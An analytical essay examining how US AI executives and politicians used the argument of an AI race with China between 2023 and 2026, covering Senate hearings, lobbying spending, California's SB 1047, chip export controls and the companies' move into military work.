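Washington's consensus on China came before the companies' repositioning. On 10 January 2023, in one of its first votes under Republican control, the House of Representatives approved a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party by 365 to 65. The same day, it approved a panel on the "weaponization" of the federal government by only 221 to 211 (House Republican Cloakroom, *Vote Series I*, 2023).

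All 65 opponents of the China committee were Democrats, but 146 other Democrats voted for it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New US House creates committee focused on competing with China*. Some opponents feared that a Republican-led panel would be too partisan, an objection to the panel rather than to competing with China.

Supporters of the select committee agreed that China was a rival but differed on what to do about it. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker, had said the committee would "expose and fight against" the Communist Party's cyber, trade and military threats, according to Roll Call (2023). Mike Thompson, a California Democrat, voted for it so that the American economy would outcompete China's, and warned the committee not to traffic in anti-Asian rhetoric (Office of Rep. Mike Thompson, *Thompson Votes to Create Select Committee on Competition*, 2023). Their differences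 left companies plenty of room to suggest their own remedies.

A Democratic administration introduced the export controls in 2022 and tightened them in October 2023, even though they reduced American chipmakers' sales. The controls are therefore better evidence that the consensus was real than a vote for a committee, which carries little risk for a politician.

But the timing also counts against this explanation. The House voted four months before Altman's first Senate testimony, in which he mostly asked for regulation. If the consensus was enough to produce race rhetoric, he should have used more of it then. CBS News reported from that hearing that senators of both parties also broadly agreed AI needed regulation, though not on how to do it. In 2023, then, an executive who talked about safety was also telling both parties what they wanted to hear, but by the summer of 2024 that was no longer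 true.

### From the Senate roadmap to the Republican platform

In May 2024 four senators, two from each party, published a roadmap for AI policy after holding nine forums with more than 150 experts. The group, led by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. Bloomberg News' *Schumer’s AI Plan Urges Billions in Spending to Challenge China* (2024) presented this spending as a way to stay ahead of rivals like China.

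The senators took that figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (The Washington Times, 2024). *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, was one of only two people the senators invited to more than one forum, and that he chaired the organisation that hosted the event where Schumer previewed the roadmap. So some of what company leaders heard from Washington in 2024 had come from their own industry a few years earlier.

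The senators still wanted safeguards, including a federal privacy law, protection for children, labels on AI-generated election material and clearer rules about who is liable for harm. They also wanted more money for the office that enforces export controls, and suggested a ban on social scoring, which they associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

The May roadmap was cautious about AGI. It noted that experts did not agree on what AGI was, and asked committees to find out how likely and how dangerous it would be. This did not suggest that Congress wanted a race to AGI, though a congressional commission recommended one six months later. If executives were copying politicians, they can't have taken the idea of a race to AGI from the roadmap.

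The senators also asked committees to work out when a powerful AI system should be subject to export controls, and when it would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons information. The China argument is therefore risky for companies, because an executive who convinces senators that AI will decide the balance of power also gives them a reason to limit who can buy it. Executives who only wanted to please Congress might have chosen a safer argument, such as jobs.

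By July, safety rules had become a partisan issue. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which subjected the most advanced models to safety testing. The platform said the order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed left-wing ideas, and that Republicans supported AI development rooted in "Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (Fortune, 2024). The passage didn't mention China, but it gave executives a reason to talk about China instead of licences, because anyone who still asked for licences that summer would have been taking one party's side months before an election the other might win.

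A few of Trump's allies had already linked the two subjects. On 17 July, eight days before Altman's article appeared in the same newspaper, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a draft executive order with a section called "Make America First in AI". The order would have started a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop weapons and other military technology, rather than a national AGI project. It would also have required an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure them against foreign adversaries.

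The draft is also weak evidence of what Trump wanted. Employees of the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials ran, had worked on it, but a spokeswoman said it wasn't the institute's official position. The campaign said that only Trump or his authorised staff could announce policy.

Trump said on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors, that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him AI would need more energy if the country was to compete with China. Altman then asked for power stations in his article.

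### Who raised China at the Senate hearings

Politicians and executives clearly borrowed from each other, but it is harder to say who started it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for an answer in the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Altman testified at the first and Amodei at the second. The hearings had 21 witnesses and produced 15 hours of recordings.

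Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then picked out passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes to identify the speakers' shared beliefs about AI. She found that speakers assumed that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. She calls this last belief AI nationalism.

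The term "AI nationalism" comes from an essay by Ian Hogarth, but Leach uses it more broadly, to cover both rivalry between countries and any claim that AI upholds American ideals. She therefore counts as examples IBM's argument that Congress should regulate only particular uses of AI, to avoid hindering innovation, and Altman's wish to protect small companies and open-source researchers. By her definition, a speaker could be an AI nationalist without thinking about China.

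Two of her examples do involve foreign rivals or models. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, accepted that the government had to act on AI but warned senators against a "state-driven approach" like China's. William Dally of Nvidia said the government had to balance national security against "preserving the U.S. lead". Nvidia sold the chips that export controls restricted, so he was using America's lead to argue for modest controls, while others in Washington used it to argue for tighter ones.

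Leach believes industry witnesses set out this way of thinking and senators then took it up, but her own examples don't support that order. Chris Coons, the senator she quotes on China, spoke at the first hearing, while Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth, although Leach attributes Dally's remark to the first. She also doesn't count how often each group raised the subject, so her method can show that senators and executives shared an idea but not who had it first.

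The official transcript of the first hearing, from the U.S. Senate, is more helpful because the order is clear:

- **Richard Blumenthal**, the Democratic chairman, said in his opening remarks that safeguards were how the country could lead the world in technology and promote "our democratic values".
- **Josh Hawley**, the senior Republican, then mentioned AI under development in China and "the countries of our adversaries".
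- **Altman**, the first witness, made his brief remark about democratic values and American leadership.
- **Lindsey Graham**, a Republican, later asked Altman to agree that China was doing AI research, and told him that any world organisation would fail if it ignored "the China part". Altman agreed about the research and argued for standards with global effect.
- **Coons**, a Democrat, put his worry about Chinese models to Christina Montgomery of IBM, along with a question about elections and European regulation. She answered the question and left China alone.

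Altman had presumably written his opening statement in advance, so he wasn't copying Blumenthal. Both used language that had been common in Washington since at least 2021. But the senators were the ones who kept bringing up China, and Montgomery passed up an ideal chance to do so.

In May 2023, John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed tests for dangerous abilities, independent audits, and a new agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. He didn't say in his answer that beating China was the most urgent task.

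At the second hearing, in July 2023, Hawley questioned the witnesses about protecting AI supply chains, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Amodei recommended policies to secure them, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023). Either could have influenced the other, and each could have had the subject in mind before the hearing.

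The hearings suggest that senators were more interested in China than Altman was, at least in public, and that he later moved towards their position. They don't show where the senators' interest came from. Some of it may have come from technology executives. Schmidt had been warning Washington about Chinese technology companies since 2017, and Mark Zuckerberg since 2018. Executives also talk to politicians in private, where they may have said much more.

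### New lobbyists in Washington

OpenAI was new to lobbying when Altman first testified. It began federal lobbying only in 2023, according to Axios, which compiled these totals from the companies' disclosures:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.2 million |
| Amazon | $17.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Google | $12 million | $12.1 million |
| ByteDance | $8.7 million | $10.2 million |
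| Microsoft | $9 million | $9.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $0.95 million | $1.7 million |
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.7 million |

OpenAI spent six and a half times as much on lobbying in 2024 as in 2023, but only about 7 per cent of what Meta spent. A company with such a small lobbying budget has good reason to choose arguments that politicians already accept, because it can't afford a long campaign to change their minds.

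ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, spent six times as much as OpenAI on lobbying in 2024, and more than Microsoft, while it fought a bill that would force it to sell TikTok or see the app banned. The spending did little to overcome Washington's consensus on China, and Congress passed the bill.

The disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not what its lobbyists said, so they can't show that OpenAI's staff were talking about China. Axios reported that AI dominated the lobbying agenda in 2024 because of the desire to outcompete China and worries about deepfakes and disinformation. It also expected technology companies to go on the offensive under Trump, as Congress spent less time on whether to hold platforms liable for harm and more on how to win a global technology race.

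OpenAI hired people who could talk to both parties. Chris Lehane, who took charge of its global affairs, was a Democratic strategist who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House. The company also hired a former aide to Graham, the Republican who had pressed Altman about licences and China. Around the election, Lehane promoted "democratic AI", which Republicans could take to mean beating the Chinese Communist Party and Democrats could take to mean protecting people's rights.

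These hires make it more plausible that OpenAI chose its arguments carefully. They don't show that Altman disbelieved those arguments, since a company with a sincere message would also want professionals to deliver it. Altman also made many of his 2024 arguments in an article under his own name, so the rhetoric didn't come only from lobbyists.

### Altman and the new president

Altman's July article suited either candidate. After Trump won, observers could see which parts of Altman's message would last under a government that wanted less regulation.

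Pringle (2024) reported in *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* that Altman congratulated Trump the day after the election and wrote that it was "critically important" for the United States to keep its lead in "developing AI with democratic values". Altman had told the Senate much the same thing in May 2023, when he was asking for a licensing agency.

In December Altman told Fox Business that the United States needed to build power supplies, chips and data centres, and that he believed Trump would be "very good at that". Pringle's title presents this as support for Trump against China, but Altman named no rival in the remarks she quotes and said only that the United States and its allies had to lead. He also made a personal donation to Trump's inauguration fund.

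Altman was more dramatic in private. The Japan Times, citing three people familiar with the call, reported that he spoke to Trump for 25 minutes days before the inauguration and told him the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's presidency. Altman had given no date for AGI in July. He also said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centres so that they could reach AGI before Chinese competitors. The pitch was made to a man who, as the newspaper put it, loved a big story and a big deal.

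If the account is right, this is the clearest case of Altman tailoring his argument about the AI race to his listener. It resembles the pitch he reportedly made to intelligence officials in 2017, which combined AGI, China and billions of dollars. But he had asked those officials for public money, whereas he brought Trump a private investment that the president could announce.

Altman also had a reason to court Trump that was unrelated to China. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left, started a competitor and sued the company. He had also given hundreds of millions of dollars to Trump's campaign and was about to run a cost-cutting department in the new administration. Any chief executive with a bitter rival that close to the president would want a friendly relationship of his own. The Japan Times described the data-centre announcement as a way to outflank Musk.

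JD Vance, the new vice president, was also a problem because he had asked whether big AI companies called for regulation to keep out new competitors. Altman replied that OpenAI had itself been "the little up-and-comer very recently", and that the country shouldn't make things harder for small companies. He had made a similar point to the Senate in 2023, so this wasn't a new concession to Vance. But in 2023 he was asking for new laws, and said only that they shouldn't stop smaller companies and researchers from innovating. By December 2024, protecting small companies was nearly all he talked about when he discussed regulation.

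In 2023, Altman had wanted a regulator that could put his company out of business. When he testified again in May 2025, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Tech Policy Press. Fortune described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. One of them asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body with no licensing power, should set AI standards. "I don't think we need it," Altman said, though he added that it could be helpful.

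This is roughly what to expect from a company that keeps the arguments both parties accept. OpenAI kept saying that America should lead, which Republicans and Democrats both liked, and dropped its call for licensing, which Republicans had come to oppose. But the election result can't have caused the change, because Altman had already left licensing out of his article in July, when either side could still have won. He may have been preparing for a Republican victory. He may also have noticed that a year of hearings had produced no licensing law, and stopped asking for one.

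There is also no reason to think Altman would have dropped the China argument if Kamala Harris had won. The Biden administration issued a National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024, so a Democratic successor would probably have welcomed the same message. The election is therefore a good test of Altman's views on regulation but not of his views on China, because neither result would have given him a reason to stop talking about the race.

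### Anthropic's quarrel with the administration

Race rhetoric alone was not enough to win favour in Washington. Amodei was at least as firm about China as anyone around Trump and wanted stricter limits on chips than the administration did, yet Anthropic was not one of its favourite companies.

In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over which uses of its technology were acceptable in classified work, and Trump officials were calling the company "woke", according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The dispute went to court. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying that quarter, up from $360,000 in the same quarter of 2025, overtaking OpenAI, which spent $1 million. Meta spent $7.1 million. Anthropic's lobbyists reported talking to lawmakers about export controls, and also about defence procurement, supply-chain risk and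 acceptable-use policies, which were the subjects of the dispute.

Anthropic had become more political, but some of its political spending went toward limiting the damage from a disagreement with the government that it could have ended by giving way. If Amodei had talked about China only to please the government, he probably would not have let the dispute go that far. This is some evidence that his politics were not just positioning, though a reputation for independence may also have helped Anthropic with its staff and some of its customers.

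## What the companies stood to gain from the argument

Company leaders used the argument about China to ask for power stations, fewer rules, free training data and limits on Chinese competitors. In each case, they argued that the government should adopt a policy because China threatens America's lead in AI, and the policy would also save or earn their company money. This works well in Washington, according to Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, who told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

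Companies rarely lobby for things that would cost them money, so it is easy to show that a company would profit from what it requests. That profit is little evidence of whether the company is right. Judging these requests requires asking whether the policy would do much to keep the United States ahead, and whether the government could get the same result in a way that was less generous to the company.

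### Data centres and Gulf money

If democracies must win the AI race, they have a fairly good reason to build infrastructure. Companies need chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity to train and run AI models, so a country that can't supply them will probably fall behind.

OpenAI had its own commercial need for government support. During 2024 Altman was looking for investors to pay for chips and data centres, including in the Gulf, where buyers of the most advanced American chips needed US approval. In November OpenAI set out its requests to Washington in an infrastructure blueprint. If officials came to see its data centres as a national asset, the company would get permits and electricity sooner, and officials would find it harder to turn away its foreign partners.

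The argument about China supports permits for data centres in the United States much better than it supports partnerships in the Gulf. If data centres decide who leads in AI, a China hawk will want them on American soil, where it is harder for Beijing to rent or steal the computing power. Altman's premise therefore gave officials a reason to refuse a project in the Gulf. Gulf investment in a Texas data centre is easier to defend, though it gives a foreign government a stake in something Altman had described as vital to American power.

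The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the idea of an AI arms race with China is a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them patronage from their own government and potentially from many others afraid of being left behind. OpenAI for Countries, the programme under which partner governments would invest in Stargate, fits this description well. Faster permits fit it less well, because they would also help Google, Anthropic and anyone else who wanted to build.

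### What SB 1047 would have required

A 2024 California bill shows more clearly how companies used China in an argument about regulation, because several of them had to take a position on the same text within a few weeks. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, usually called SB 1047. It targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train.

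Before training such a model, a company would have had to do three things:

- protect it against theft and misuse;
- make sure that it could shut down every copy under its control;
- write a safety and security protocol, which included tests of whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

The company would then have had to review the protocol every year, as the law firm Pillsbury explained. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would also have required yearly audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Those incidents included the theft of a model's weights, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog.

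SB 1047 did not create licences. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies would not need a government agency's permission to train a model. The bill therefore required less of companies than the licensing Altman had suggested to the Senate in 2023. But it was a state bill, and Altman had wanted a federal agency.

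### "Let China take the lead"

Opponents of the bill were already saying that it would help China before Altman published his article on 25 July. Fortune (2024) had listed this among their complaints ten days earlier, along with the bill's vague wording and the fear that developers would be liable for what customers did with their models.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the claim most loudly. It launched a website, stopsb1047.com, where it said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, as reported in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm had stakes in nearly 100 companies developing AI, including start-ups that built or relied on open models.

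Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener on 2 August that this was the worst time to impose unproven burdens on the industry, because Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models. It also warned that developers might leave California for other states or countries, including China.

The first half of this argument was reasonable, since Epoch AI's later scores suggest that the gap had narrowed by that summer. The second half was much weaker. A company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would not reduce America's lead, and Andreessen Horowitz itself argued that developers could escape the bill by leaving the state. A company that moved to China would lose access to the best chips, which would be a greater burden than writing a safety protocol.

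Whether the bill would have helped China therefore depends on how much it would have slowed the companies that stayed. In July 2024 the best Chinese models were about 15 months behind the best American ones by Epoch's scores. If testing and paperwork had delayed every American release by two months, the lead would have fallen to 13 months and stayed there, because each new model would have been late by the same amount. A lasting slowdown in research would have mattered more. If American companies had progressed 10 per cent more slowly while China kept to the old American pace, the lead would have shrunk by about 1.2 months a year, and China would have needed more than a decade to close it. An opponent who believed that AGI was two or three years away would have had little reason to worry about that. Someone who expected a much larger slowdown would have had more reason to worry, but would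 have needed to explain what would cause it.

Andreessen Horowitz said that the bill's $100 million threshold would soon apply to start-ups, that executives would have to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury, and that fines for repeated violations could reach 30 per cent of the cost of a model's computing power. Investors had reason to worry about all of these, although the legislature softened the bill later that month. But one piece of the firm's evidence was wrong. To show how fast the bill's reach would grow, it cited a computing threshold for fine-tuning, which means adapting an already trained model, and counted existing models above that threshold. Its examples, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, had instead been trained from scratch.

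In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accused the firm of repeatedly misleading the public about the bill. The firm had also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill.

### Two letters on one day

On 21 August, OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about the bill. Both companies were based in San Francisco and trained the kind of models the bill covered, and both chief executives wanted democracies to lead in AI.

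OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it affected national security and competitiveness. He thought states lacked the expertise to deal with biological or nuclear risks and would compete with Washington for the few people who had it. He also said clear federal rules would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China" and spread democratic values. He cited Altman's article, published less than four weeks earlier.

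Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to enforcement by California's attorney general and a new state board. But he did not say that any of the safety duties were wrong, and he said OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely.

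Kwon's case therefore rests on the federal rules that would replace the state's. He named three bills that OpenAI supported in Congress. By his description, one would give legal backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, one would give more researchers access to AI resources, and one would fund AI education. None would require OpenAI to test a model. A company can sincerely prefer federal regulation and still benefit a great deal from opposing the only binding rules on offer.

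The letter also left out the part of SB 1047 that OpenAI had most reason to like, its security requirements. The bill would have required every covered company to protect its models and report any theft of weights within three days. In his July article, Altman's first proposal for staying ahead of authoritarian governments was to protect model weights from theft. If stealing weights is one of the quickest ways for China to catch up, the bill might have helped preserve America's lead. Kwon cited the article for its suggestion that America share AI with its allies, but did not mention the security proposal.

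Anthropic (2024) reached a different conclusion in a letter from Amodei to Newsom. He thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Most of the costs would fall on large developers such as Anthropic, which he thought could manage them. He expected that models people could seriously misuse would arrive within perhaps one to three years.

Amodei agreed with Kwon that in theory the federal government might be best placed to handle risks to national security. But he doubted that Congress would act in time, so he thought California's bill was worth considering. The two companies' real disagreement was over how soon Congress would act. Anyone who expected a federal law within a year could reasonably oppose a state one, but after 15 months of Senate hearings without a licensing law, Amodei's expectation was more likely to be right.

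Dario Amodei did not mention China in his August 2024 letter on California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. This is surprising because he had asked senators to secure the chip supply chain in 2023 and published his entente strategy seven weeks after the letter. He could have used China to argue against the bill, as OpenAI's Jason Kwon did, or for it, by pointing to its protections against model theft.

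Anthropic had its own interests in SB 1047. It already had a safety policy similar to the one the bill required, while Amodei noted that some competitors had none, so the rules would have cost those competitors more. Anthropic had also persuaded legislators to weaken the bill by offering its support in return for amendments in an earlier letter. They dropped a planned Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic still complained that the protections for whistleblowers were too broad.

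### What the difference reveals

One test of motive is whether companies' positions vary with their interests, and the bill allows an unusually clean comparison. OpenAI opposed it and used the China argument, as did Andreessen Horowitz, while Anthropic gave it lukewarm support and didn't mention China. Worry about China can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic argued differently, because Amodei was at least as worried as Altman, but their positions on the bill did differ.

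This suggests that companies used the argument when it helped their case, rather than whenever they thought about China. But the evidence is weak, since it comes from only two companies. A supporter of the bill might also have left China out to avoid confusing readers, because most people took a mention of China in a debate about regulation as a reason for less regulation.

Other companies opposed the bill for ordinary commercial reasons. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and that Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. The Nation (2024) reported in mid-August that no major AI company supported the bill, though Musk backed it later that month.

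Some people who had spent their careers thinking about military rivals also supported the bill. According to a press release from Wiener, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, they included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. People with that background would be unlikely to back the bill if they thought it would give China the lead, though their support doesn't prove that it was harmless.

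The bill passed both houses, and Newsom vetoed it in September (Longterm Wiki has a copy of the legislative record). The China argument may have had little to do with the veto. Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also told Newsom that the bill would harm the state's AI industry, and a governor has more direct reasons to care about jobs in San Francisco than about the balance of power in Asia. In December, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) described the firm's campaign as a "winning crusade". Casado, an a16z partner, told a conference that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation.

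Companies kept using the argument against state laws. In a later letter to Newsom, OpenAI again called for consistent federal rules to keep "America's edge over the PRC". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive said that differing state laws would give China an opportunity. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. Transformer reported that the fund opposed policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

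### One reason for every request

In early 2025, the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include. OpenAI's reply of 13 March mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, according to Transformer, which called beating China the company's "all-purpose catchphrase". OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", the target year in Beijing's 2017 AI plan.

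Transformer is not a neutral judge of the companies. Its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), focuses on catastrophic risks and is therefore likely to favour regulation. The foundation also pays for the fellowship of the journalist who wrote the article, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses the funding, and the article criticises some groups that the foundation has supported. Readers can easily check the count of mentions against OpenAI's text, but they should treat "catchphrase" as an opponent's description.

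The same reason applies differently to three of OpenAI's requests. One was for the government to speed up the building of data centres, which follows from OpenAI's premises, as explained above.

It also asked for federal agencies to use more AI, which would give OpenAI a very large potential customer. This request is indirectly connected to competition with China, because a government that uses AI well may become more effective, and Wang had warned that Beijing was spending far more than Washington on doing so. But government use of AI has little to do with who builds AGI first, and agencies could buy from Google or Anthropic instead. Beijing's planners also emphasise the use of AI, so this request did concern the race that China had actually announced.

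In the last request, OpenAI asked the government to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. American courts had not settled whether a company may train a model on books and articles without the owners' permission, and newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over it. The argument from competition is that Chinese developers will use the same books and articles regardless of American law, so American companies will fall behind if they can't use them too.

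That is a good argument for letting American companies use the material, but not for letting them use it free of charge, because a model learns just as much from a book that its developer has paid for. The obstacle is that nobody can negotiate with millions of separate owners, and Congress could remove it by letting companies train on anything for a fixed fee. Such a law would not put America behind China in access to data, and OpenAI would pay authors. The company could rightly reply that fees would leave it less money for chips, but salaries and electricity do the same.

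Copyright was also new to the list. Altman had not included it among his four proposals of July 2024, although *The New York Times* had already sued OpenAI over it in December 2023. Some time between the two documents, OpenAI seems to have realized that its existing argument about China could also support a request on copyright.

The plan the White House published that summer called for faster approval of infrastructure and more government use of AI, and it discouraged states from regulating AI. OpenAI got much of what it had asked for, though the administration's AI advisers already wanted most of it.

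### The case that the race serves the companies

In an analysis included in the record of an April 2025 House hearing, the AI Now Institute (2025) found that companies used the race with China most noticeably to resist antitrust action, resist privacy law and obtain public money for AI. The institute keeps a timeline of such statements. It accused the industry of promoting the antitrust argument "cynically" and pointed out that President Biden's order on competition was based on the opposite view, that a competitive technology industry best serves the national interest. The analysis treats Biden's order as current policy, so it was probably written during his presidency, which would mean the pattern was visible before Trump returned to office.

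As early as 2018, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his Senate hearing cited China as a reason not to break up Facebook. By 2025, companies had applied the same reasoning to safety tests and copyright.

In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that many people promoting the race story stand to gain from it through investments, looser regulation and other kinds of influence. He argues that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, an executive who warns about a Chinese rival may be thinking more about an American one. Transformer's article came out of a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, so the article and Ó hÉigeartaigh should count as one source.

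The article distinguishes Anthropic from most of the industry. It links Anthropic's support for chip controls to the company's worldview, and does not mention that the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. It is more critical of Aschenbrenner, describing his fund as a lucrative use of the race story. Anthropic may deserve the gentler treatment, since it also supported rules that would bind itself. But the article's funder has ties to Anthropic, which is a reason to examine the difference more closely.

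In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asked whether deregulation would make a country safer even if the race were real. He gave the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any amount of oversight. His main example is a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House passed the ban in May 2025 after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but it did not become law.

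According to Abiri, giving up regulation to win the AI race, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows companies down a lot, and moving faster without safeguards improves security. He thinks all three are false because rivals catch up within months, good rules can help an industry, and unregulated models would spread the means to attack computer networks and make biological weapons. If each country drops its rules because the other might, he argues, both end up less safe.

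Abiri's last point is the most convincing, because a weapon that a careless American company makes available endangers Americans whichever country is ahead. His evidence for the other two is thinner. To show that leads vanish, he cites a fall in the American advantage on Chatbot Arena from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, but on Epoch's harder tests the gap hardly changed in the second half of 2024. Much of the research he cites on the effects of regulation concerns environmental rules. Carmakers may well have benefited from pollution standards, but cars do not usually go out of date within six months, as AI models can.

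Abiri concludes that the belief survives because it serves companies that dislike oversight and politicians who prefer simple stories. That may be why, but many people hold mistaken beliefs about national security without profiting from them.

A bigger problem with the evidence from AI Now and Transformer is that it consists mainly of cases in which a company talked about China and stood to gain. Testing whether gain was the cause would also require counting the cases in which a company could have profited from the argument but didn't use it, and those in which a company used it even though doing so hurt it. The SB 1047 letters provide one case of the first kind, if Anthropic's support for the bill was good for its business. Anthropic's ban on customers with Chinese owners comes closest to the second kind.

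Company leaders can also sincerely believe an argument that benefits their companies. In a discussion at Brookings in June 2026, Edelman said that some people on both sides absolutely see AI as a race, though he did not think this drove most American policy. Transformer also acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". An executive might firmly believe the claim about China, and believe that it justifies more data centres, but have little idea whether it justifies free use of other people's books, even though the company's policy staff will put all three claims in the same document.

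### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Companies that sell different things disagree most openly about China. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the government should control the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world (Axios, *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, 2025). The Trump administration was then planning to let AMD and Nvidia sell some chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

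Amodei's company buys chips and Su's sells them, so each took the side that suited their company, and both said their position was good for the country. Su's argument became more popular as the market changed. According to Phenomenal World (2025), American technology companies had made as much profit as they could from the controls and were looking for customers abroad, while the government had moved from guarding its chips to exporting a package of chips, data storage and models.

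The controls may not have protected companies like Anthropic from competition. According to Phenomenal World, they were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted, with chips designed to comply with the rules, models that need less computing power, and better software. Those qualities make a model cheap to run. If shortages led Chinese companies to build cheap models, the controls helped create the competitors that later took customers from Anthropic, and a chief executive who wanted only profit might have done better to accept Nvidia's sales to China. Without the controls, though, the same companies might have had models that were both cheap and better.

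The argument shifted from chips to models in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed as well as the best American systems, according to Axios.

Within days, American company leaders gave Washington conflicting advice. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued on 24 July that open models gave American developers and cybersecurity teams more tools. He gathered support from other companies for a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Three days later, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, tighter controls on chips, and limits on distillation.

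Critics had already accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and they could easily make the same accusation here. Anthropic charges for access to its models, so it loses money when customers switch to Kimi K3. Mandatory testing is also a heavier burden on companies that publish weights, because they can't fix a model that people have already downloaded. But the same reasoning applies to Huang, because people who download a free model still need chips to run it, and Nvidia sells more of those chips than anyone else.

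Amodei did not ask for a blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models, although a ban would have helped Anthropic most. This counts only slightly in his favour, because a ban on files that people can copy would be hard to enforce and a moderate request is more likely to succeed.

The details of the rules would be more revealing. If the danger is that anyone can download a powerful model and misuse it, an American open-weight model is as dangerous as a Chinese one with the same abilities. A testing law that covered both, as well as Anthropic's closed models, would address the danger Amodei described. A law that covered only Chinese models would leave most of that danger in place and remove a competitor.

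## The companies' move into defence and intelligence work

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from the uses it prohibited. By December it had agreed to help Anduril, an American weapons maker, defend troops against drones. Anthropic and Meta had also opened their models to military or intelligence agencies by then. In the same year, the three companies' leaders began arguing that democracies must win the AI race. The leaders may have used this argument to make military customers acceptable to staff and the public, or they may have sought military customers because they believed the argument.

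### Rules that changed before the rhetoric

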